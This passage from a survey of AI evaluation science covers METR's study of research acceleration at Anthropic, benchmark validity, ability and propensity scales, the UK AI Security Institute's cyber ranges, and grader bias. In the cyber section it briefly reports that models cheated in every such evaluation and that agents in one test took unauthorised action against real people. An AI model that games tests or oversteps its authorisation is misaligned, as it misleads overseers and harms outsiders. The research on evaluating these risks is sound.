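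WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers train for. Only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real change could have gone unnoticed. Still, the three measures that did accelerate are all heavy on mathematics and programming, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answer. The acceleration may be much weaker in other kinds of work.

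### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the recent growth in Epoch's index.

In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine whether AI was speeding up its research. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on this for over eleven weeks and interviewed around 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed,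 and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. This wider range is METR's judgement based on everything it saw, not a statistical interval.

The estimate depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models, which outsiders cannot use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the pace before or after it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's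 Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably helped start it in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for these conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Public discussion relies so heavily on the index partly because it is what Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

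METR took no payment, but the arrangement still has weaknesses. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

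The number matters in practice because Anthropic's responsible scaling policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

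Forecasters also reacted strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They now expect that in 2027 a company would prefer automated researchers to a team of the best human researchers. The forecaster among them who expected this soonest had previously put the chance of it happening before 2029 at 50%.

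Cotra's reasoning shows that the implied gain in researchers' effective labour depends heavily on whether the true figure is nearer 1.4 or 2. Suppose that half of normal progress comes from compute and half from better algorithms, and that compute keeps growing as before. For overall progress to double, algorithmic progress must triple, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. Suppose also that researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the effective labour. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithmic progress is 1.8 times as fast and takes 3.2 times the labour. For a doubling, Cotra's own estimate is about tenfold, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff have informally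 reported, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

OpenAI also has its own series. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) lists an "OpenAI ECI" among the company's research outputs, next to lines of code changed and experiments run. Outsiders can't easily compare two companies' series unless the companies publish enough shared results to link them.

### Is the acceleration real?

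The blogger nostalgebraist made the most specific challenge to METR's reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, pointing out that the acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, roughly doubled its pace and pulled ahead. Anthropic's pace did not change until late 2025, when it doubled. Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times, and the industry is not moving four times as fast. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to help from AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's doubling may be the result of the same improvement in training, a year later.

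This fits the public data well, including the drop to 1.4 when METR added other developers. It also partly agrees with METR, which thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration. The disagreement is over what is keeping the pace high now, and the evidence for METR's answer is in the redacted material. New data should help, because Anthropic's scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate if it adopted a better training method late, but should bend upwards again if AI is doing more and more of the research. The detection method's high rate of false alarms is a good reason to wait for more than one or two models before deciding.

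Saying that the rate of progress has "doubled" also assumes that each point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. The ratio of two growth rates doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit, but it does depend on this assumption. If each point above 150 took half as much real improvement as each point below it, growth of 15 points a year below 150 and 30 points a year above it would represent the same rate of real improvement.

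Equal steps on the scale have a definite meaning, because each unit of capability multiplies the odds of success on any given benchmark by the same factor. But equal changes in the odds needn't be equally hard to achieve or equally useful. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that step was bigger than all earlier progress combined. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it is about 0.22 units, or five months of ordinary progress. Neither scale is the natural one, so the meaning of a threshold set at "twice as fast" depends on which scale the company uses. The company should state and justify its choice in advance.

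Agreement between the index and time horizons is reassuring, but less than an R² of 0.85 suggests. Both rise with release date, and any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. A harder test would be whether the index predicts which of two models released in the same month has the longer time horizon. The two measures also share a bias towards tasks that a program can score. If developers got better at training for such tasks without improving much elsewhere, both measures would accelerate together. The gain in some abilities would be real, but the agreement would be weak evidence of a general gain. The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opened with the claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and mentioned "well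 specified tasks" only further down.

### Capability or model size?

Scores on many tests can rise and fall together for reasons other than a general ability. Suppose a researcher gives tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed to children aged four to twelve. The scores will be strongly correlated, because older children do better on all three. The single factor that best summarises the results will mostly reflect age, so it would be wrong to call it intelligence.

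Kearns argues that model size plays the part of age in many analyses of benchmarks. Methods borrowed from psychology go straight from scores to abilities and leave size out, since human test-takers have nothing like it. Observational scaling laws, like those of Ruan's team, do relate abilities to scale, but they treat every benchmark score as exact. Any noise or annotation error in the scores then ends up in the estimated abilities. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, has two steps:

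ability = effect of size + whatever size does not explain

score = weighted combination of abilities + measurement error

Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The structured model fitted the data better than the psychologists' approach after accounting for complexity, and it did not produce the dominant factor that was a proxy for model size. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

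Kearns did not test the Epoch index, and the objection applies to it only in part. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, so much of the difference between weak and strong models is scale. But they also estimate that better methods account for over half of each year's gain, which a pure measure of size could not show. Applying the structured model to the leading systems would be useful, but it requires each model's size, which OpenAI and others keep secret.

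### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

A general capability score also makes it possible to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used principal component analysis to summarise dozens of models' results on standard capability benchmarks as one number per model. They then calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety benchmark matched the ranking by capability. If the match is close, a developer can raise its safety score just by making a more capable model. The researchers use the term safetywashing for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

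Scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and tests of moral knowledge. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks correlated with it much less. On a test of knowledge useful for building weapons, more capable models scored as less safe. The result could also depend on the metric. Brier scores correlated with capability because they improve when a model gets more answers right as well as when its confidence matches its accuracy, while a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy did not.

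Later studies suggest that these relationships are not fixed, and the trends Canale collected conflict on jailbreaks in particular. A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample, and new training methods can change it.

A safety benchmark that correlates strongly with general capability can't show whether a developer's safety work achieved anything beyond the general improvement in its models. The benchmark still has some value, because a model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions, which benefits users. A weak correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability. A developer that claims a safety gain should therefore show that its model does better than others of equal capability, and that the difference persists when someone repeats the test.

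## General ability scales: explaining what a test measures

A single capability index can't explain why a model passes one test and fails another. That requires knowing what each test demands, which benchmark makers often leave unclear. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 22% of the papers never defined the property they set out to test. The reviewers judged 48% of the definitions in the other papers contested, which is common for properties such as "harmlessness", so only about four papers in ten had a widely accepted definition. Only 16% of the papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

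In more than a quarter of the papers, researchers chose at least some tasks because they were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing questions from the AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can calculate with larger ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a set format, so they partly tested formatting.

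These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A benchmark with a vague definition may still contain good tasks, and someone has to examine the tasks to find out.

### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature in April 2026, explains what a test measures using 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating a task's demands. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+". Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover fields of knowledge. In the Sally-Anne task, for example, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This task might rate 4 for understanding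 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The other two rubrics cover things that make a task harder without requiring more ability. "Atypicality" is how unusual the task is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. "Volume" is how long the task takes, and is proportional to the logarithm of the time a competent person needs. Ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder than one addition, but they need no better grasp of arithmetic. A 19th rating records how hard it is to guess the answer, and is 75% for a question with four options.

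GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. For example, it rated one medical question 5 for knowledge of applied science, which includes medicine, and 4 for knowledge of natural science. It gave the question 3 for comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or less for everything else. These 18 ratings are the question's demand profile. A benchmark's profile shows how many of its questions fall at each level of each scale.

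### From results to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on all the questions. The weakest, OpenAI's old Babbage model, got 10% right and the strongest, o1, got 84%. To estimate a model's ability on one scale, they kept only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one that scale measures. The medical question therefore counts only towards applied science, at level 5. They calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

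Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on about 3,800 questions, and averaged 62% on them. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

The estimate also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, unlike estimates from the item response model or the Epoch index. Zhou and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tried to extract underlying abilities from many models' scores. One found three abilities and the other, a few months later, found only one, probably because the two studies used different models.

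The profiles separated effects that an average score would mix together. Knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training models to reason at length improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in small models. It also seemed to improve their understanding of other minds, but only about 300 questions tested that. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model showed little improvement over the second-largest on nearly every scale.

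### What the benchmarks turned out to demand

A good test of an ability needs questions at many levels of that ability, and should demand little else. Many benchmarks failed to meet one or both of these requirements. A set of civil service exam questions, which its makers present as a test of logical reasoning, also made considerable demands on almost every other scale. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. The paper found that quality varied a lot between benchmarks, so Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) overstates the finding when it summarises it as "Current AI benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure".

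The published version applies the scales to the dispute over whether language models can reason. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated further benchmarks that people cite on either side:

| Benchmark | Typical reasoning demand | Other large demands |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (elementary arithmetic) | about 1 | none |
| GSM8K (primary-school word problems) | low | none |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 2 to 3 | mathematical knowledge |
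| GPQA (expert science questions) | about 3 | scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard (olympiad problems) | about 4 | mathematical knowledge |
| USAMO 2025 (olympiad proofs) | 4 to 5 | mathematical knowledge, volume |

A small DeepSeek reasoning model scored nearly 100% on GSM8K, 62% on the easier half of OlymMATH and 13% on the harder half. These scores could support opposite conclusions about whether it can reason. The profiles suggest that it reasons well up to about level 3 and poorly at level 4. They also show that some tests are hard because of demands other than reasoning. Diamond, the harder subset of GPQA, demands slightly less reasoning than the full set, although developers often cite it as evidence of reasoning. Its extra difficulty comes mainly from the knowledge it requires.

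Zhou and colleagues make a similar argument about *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely publicised 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues. The paper found that reasoning models suddenly failed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles became large enough. On the scales, a larger puzzle rates higher mostly on volume, not on reasoning. Moving three discs takes at least 7 moves and moving ten takes at least 1,023, but the rules for each move are the same. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the three-disc puzzle 99% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle only 36% of the time.

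This explains the sudden failure well, but it settles the dispute partly by definition. Many people would say that keeping a thousand steps in order is part of reasoning. METR uses task length as its main measure of difficulty, while these scales treat it as a distraction. The right choice depends on what someone wants to know about the model, so a rubric can't determine it.

### Predicting success on a new task

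The simplest prediction compares abilities with demands. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues calculate a chance of success, p = σ(ability − demand), using the same S-shaped function σ as the Epoch index. They then combine the 18 chances with the chance of guessing correctly, g:

prediction = [(p₁^r + p₂^r + … + p₁₈^r + g^r) / 19]^(1/r)

Setting r = 1 gives the ordinary average, and lower values give more weight to the scales where the model is weakest. Of the values tested, r = 0.25 worked best.

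Suppose a model has an ability of 4 on every scale, and nobody could guess the answer to the medical question. Its chance of success is σ(−1), or 27%, on applied science, 50% on natural science, 73% on the three scales with a demand of 3, and at least 88% on the rest. The formula combines these into a prediction of 66%. If the model's ability in applied science rose from 4 to 6, the prediction would rise only to 69%. Such a small increase is implausible, because a model that lacks the medical knowledge will probably fail however easy the question is to read. The formula ranks tasks fairly well, but its probabilities are off by about 11 percentage points on average.

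The main predictions therefore come from a random forest, a large set of decision trees that sort questions by rules such as "applied science above 3". The researchers train one forest per model on the questions' ratings and the model's past results, without using the ability profile. They score each forest by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

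They compared the forest that used the ratings with two predictors that used the text of the question. One was a Llama model fine-tuned for the purpose, and the other was a forest that used numerical summaries of the words. On new questions from tasks included in training, the ratings and Llama predictors both scored 0.84, and the word-summary predictor scored 0.81. On tasks left out of training, the ratings predictor scored 0.81, Llama 0.79 and the word-summary predictor 0.74.

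The advantage over Llama is therefore small, about two more correct rankings in every hundred pairs. The probabilities were much better, however, with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for Llama. Once the ratings existed, training a forest took four seconds, while training the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

When the researchers held out entire benchmarks, the score for the predictor that used the ratings fell to 0.75, and the scores for the text-based predictors fell much further. Reasoning models had the largest drops, which is worrying because nearly all leading models are now reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute these drops to a shortage of very hard questions and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the benchmarks cover.

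The published version also gives results for forests with less information:

| Information used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One overall difficulty rating | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

For the last row, the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, this single rating improved on guessing by about four fifths as much as the full set of scales did. The detailed scales are still useful for explaining why a model fails, but much of their ability to predict failure on unfamiliar benchmarks comes from capturing how difficult a question is overall.

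### Propensities and the ideal band

The scales cover only what models can do. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the paper's authors hoped to extend them to propensities (what models tend to do) and use them in safety testing. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did so in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), but they first had to change the mathematics, because more ability never hurts in the usual mathematical model, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can cause failure. For example, an AI model that is too willing to answer makes things up, and one that is too cautious withholds correct answers it could give.

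Suppose a model must choose the best bet among a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so it should take the $30 bet. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Each task therefore has an ideal band, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and a model with propensity θ has a chance of success of

P = A × σ(a × (θ − l)) × σ(a × (u − θ))

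The first σ is low if the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is low if it has too much. The constant a sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and the factor A scales the curve so that success is certain in the middle. If the band for the bet runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion, the full formula gives a 100% chance of success at −1, about 54% at either edge and 4% at 3. When the upper limit is infinitely high, the second σ equals 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one-way curve for ability.

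Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, answering beyond one's knowledge, and preferring red to blue. They wrote about 250 easy questions for each, so that failures would come from the propensity and not from a lack of ability. They then told 12 models to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths. The measured propensity usually had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed one, but for GPT-4o on introversion the correlation was only 0.60. With no instructions, one Llama model was strongly risk-seeking, at −2.8.

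This is good evidence that the scale can detect a tendency researchers have deliberately induced. It is weaker evidence about tendencies that arise in training, and none of the four tendencies is a serious danger like deception.

To test whether propensities help prediction, the team added three propensity ratings to the 18 ability ratings on six of Zhou's benchmarks. On benchmarks left out of the predictor's training data, AUROC rose for 10 of the 12 models. The average gain was 0.019, which is only about two more correct rankings per hundred pairs. On benchmarks included in the training data, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Some of the larger gain may come from general information about difficulty in the extra ratings. Adding three ratings that are irrelevant to the tasks would be a useful comparison.

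### How far to trust the scales

Using a language model as the rater is a concern, especially since GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested and the easiest to predict. Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against the consensus of five people. Average agreement was 0.86, slightly higher than the people's initial agreement with each other. Researchers usually consider 0.7 good on this index. When DeepSeek-V3 did the rating instead, predictions were almost as accurate, and GPT-4o was still the easiest model to predict. Reordering the options in multiple-choice questions barely changed the ratings.

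These checks make it unlikely that the results are a quirk of GPT-4o, but some individual ratings were far off. For a question about the results of fertilisation, people rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

The levels are also less precise than they look. Zhou and colleagues say that at level L, a group of 10^L people should have a 95% chance of including someone who gets the answer right. This implies that about a quarter of people would succeed at level 1, 3 in 1,000 at level 3 and 3 in 100,000 at level 5. If the Sally-Anne task were at level 4, only 3 people in 10,000 would pass it, but most children can by about the age of five. The ratings put tasks in a sensible order, but they don't justify Zhou and colleagues' term "ratio scale", which implies that an ability of 4 is twice an ability of 2.

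The categories come from human psychology, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way. Zhou and colleagues reply that their scales predicted much better than two rival taxonomies, including Bloom's, which teachers use to classify learning goals. But six scales did nearly as well as all 19 ratings on new benchmarks, so good predictions can't establish that there are 18 distinct abilities.

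Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, start from test results instead of rubrics. They analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and settled on a structure with one general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark. Some questions were still more closely related than this structure could explain. Their method infers from the data which questions belong together, but the result depends on which models people submitted. Researchers could combine the two approaches by checking whether scores on questions with similar rubric ratings rise and fall together across thousands of models.

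Newer models are a bigger problem. The strongest model in the study came out in 2024, and the top rating of "5+" doesn't distinguish hard questions from much harder ones. If a model passes most questions at that level, the data can't show where its success rate would fall to 50%. To fill this gap, Zhou and colleagues assume that every model fails completely at level 20 and give this made-up point half the total weight when fitting the curve, so an estimated ability of 7 depends heavily on that assumption.

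The proposed solution is to add harder levels, which should hardly affect the estimates for older models. That would work in principle, but the rater would have to judge tasks it may be unable to solve. Reusing the current scales doesn't address this problem. *Scales++* (2025), for instance, uses 16 of them to choose smaller test sets, again with ratings from GPT-4o.

The ratings also cover only written questions, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks involve acting over many steps. The bug report in a SWE-bench task may be short and simple, but the task's demands depend on what the model finds in the code and on any mistakes it makes. Rating the instructions alone would miss most of those demands.

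## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges: measuring a dangerous capability

Breaking into a company's network is another task where most of what is required becomes clear only along the way. To test whether AI models can do it, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks and lets the models attack them. Because this capability is dangerous, a score that is too low could do as much harm as one that is too high.

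### From puzzles to a simulated network

AISI's earlier hacking tests were mostly "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model finds a weakness in a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. No model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

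A cyber range is a simulated company network that experts build from many connected computers. In AISI's earlier ranges, they arranged the security weaknesses into a chain that starts once the attacker has access to the network. "The Last Ones", the small range that AISI used in April 2026, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. A run is complete only if the model takes over the whole network, but AISI also counts the steps reached, so an incomplete run still provides some information.

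A puzzle tests one skill at a time. On a range, the model also has to choose what to try next, remember what it has learned and recover from dead ends. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, suggests how much these added demands matter. On Irregular's single-skill challenges in network attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 100%. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

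Failing a range doesn't always show that a model lacks the skill the range is meant to test. Mythos Preview at first failed "Cooling Tower", a range about the systems that control industrial machinery, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. The failure was therefore not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

### Three rounds of results in 2026

| Reported | Model | Range | Completed attacks |
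|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's results for the newer version, which raised the number of completions from 3 to 6. That rise alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more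 likely. The Decoder reported that by then the best models had saturated AISI's tests and were so far above earlier trends that forecasting had become unreliable.

AISI spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing confidential research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network is "hardened", or strongly protected, and AISI chose not to plant a way in. The models start with network access but no account. They are told only to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, which they prove by obtaining a specified secret.

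AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved the range in every completed run. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With equal success rates, the models differ mainly in time and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's forecast was wrong even though it had been testing similar models for three years.

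After twelve successes in a row, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 100%, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time. AISI tested only one hardened network, so this range applies to more runs on that network and not to hardened networks in general.

The 11 of 11 figure also depends on what counts as a completed run. It is fair if AISI left out only runs that crashed for technical reasons, but if it had left out a run in which the model was stuck, the right figure would be 11 of 12.

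### How hard the tester has to try

In July 2025, AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments, which is listed in its *Science of Evaluations*. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that testers can miss a model's abilities by doing too little elicitation, or overestimate them by tuning their methods too closely to the test.

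Suppose a model passes half of all tasks whatever the prompt. A tester tries 20 prompts on ten tasks each and reports the best result. If the results are independent, there is a two-in-three chance that at least one prompt scores 80% or more by luck. The tester should then try the winning prompt on new tasks, where the score will probably fall back towards 50%. The guide also recommends that testers record every change, their reason for it and its effect on the results.

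The compute budget matters as much as the prompt. AISI gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at the limit. In later work, AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear, which tasks they can solve and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A failure therefore shows only that the model couldn't do the task within that budget. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. A serious attacker is unlikely to stop at spending $85, so AISI's graphs of steps completed against tokens used are more useful than a single score.

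When a model succeeds, someone also has to check how it reached the goal, because AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In one routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened the security of its tests.

### Pooling a few runs across tasks

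Long tasks are expensive to run, so testers often have only a handful of runs of each. Estimating each task's success rate separately gives very noisy results, while averaging across all tasks hides the differences between them. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents the statistical method AISI uses to address this. The method is hierarchical because it groups runs by task and tasks by field. It is Bayesian because it starts with a range of plausible success rates and uses the results to narrow that range.

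Suppose a model attempts tasks A to E five times each and passes 15 of the 25 runs, or 60%. With so few runs, scores would differ by luck even if every task were equally hard. In this example, luck accounts for about half of the variance between tasks. The best compromise is then to move each task's score halfway towards the average, which has the same effect as adding five imaginary runs with a 60% pass rate:

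| Task | Passes | Estimate from this task alone | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | (5 + 3) / 10 = 80% |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | (4 + 3) / 10 = 70% |
| C, D and E | 2 of 5 each | 40% | (2 + 3) / 10 = 50% |
| F, added later | 0 of 1 | 0% | (0 + 3) / 6 = 50% |

Task F changes most because one failed run is very little evidence. HiBayES applies the same idea to log-odds, can handle more levels, and gives an uncertainty range for each estimate.

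Pooling assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to help estimate performance on another, which is risky when the concern is one dangerous skill. The model may really be exceptional at task A, in which case 80% is too low. More runs would correct this, since after 50 passes in 50 runs of task A, the same five imaginary runs would lower the estimate only to 96%.

The method also helps with safety thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a company that becomes concerned when a model passes 25% of a test, and ask why 25.1% should be alarming and 24.9% harmless. If a model passes 6 of 20 independent runs, and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is about a 74% chance that its true success rate is above 25%. The company could decide in advance how high that probability must be before it acts.

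*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, presented in 2026, compared this approach with three others. On an agent benchmark, the approach's estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from the cluster bootstrap, the best-known alternative for clustered results. A stable estimate can still be wrong, and the comparison promotes the HiBayES software, so an independent test would be useful.

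Other statisticians are more cautious about small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces software that does not report any statistic for a sample smaller than 15. This limit is sensible when comparing two models that perform similarly, but it would exclude Zero Energy's 12 runs, where the difference between no successes and 12 is obvious without statistics.

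### Checking the automated graders

On a cyber range, the model either obtains the secret or doesn't. Many of AISI's other tests ask for long written answers, and a second language model, called an autograder, marks them. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) describes a 2024 test that asked models to plan the genetic modification of a petunia. The autograder marked each answer ten times on a ten-point scale written by experts, and AISI used the median.

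Human experts then re-marked a sample of the answers that the autograder had judged workable, and downgraded more than 70% of them. The autograder had often been too lenient about one detail that the scale required. Marking each answer ten times made the grades more repeatable but no less lenient. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists other known faults of autograders, including a preference for long answers and for their own writing.

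Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a score. If t is the share of answers that are really correct, then

reported score = t × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − t) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the autograder accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that is right 20% of the time scores 42%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 78%, so a true gap of 60 points looks like 36. Subtracting 0.3 from the reported score and dividing by 0.6 recovers the true score. Lee and colleagues estimate the autograder's error rates from a set of answers that people have marked, and widen the confidence interval because that set is limited.

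This correction fails if the autograder treats models differently, for example by favouring answers from its own family. AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework that estimates the tested model's performance and the autograder's biases together. In simplified form:

grade = quality of the answer + leniency of the grader + effect of length + effect of shared family

The version presented at a 2026 conference, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, demonstrates the framework on simulated examples, which are a good first check because the researchers know the true biases. Bias is harder to measure on real answers, since a longer answer may also be a better one. Human grades can help separate the effect of length from that of quality, but only if the graders don't share the autograder's bias toward longer answers.

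### Comparing results between governments

Governments can compare results most directly by testing a model together. The UK and US institutes agreed to do this in April 2024 and jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. In 2025 a wider group held a joint exercise on how to test agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber threats. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models.

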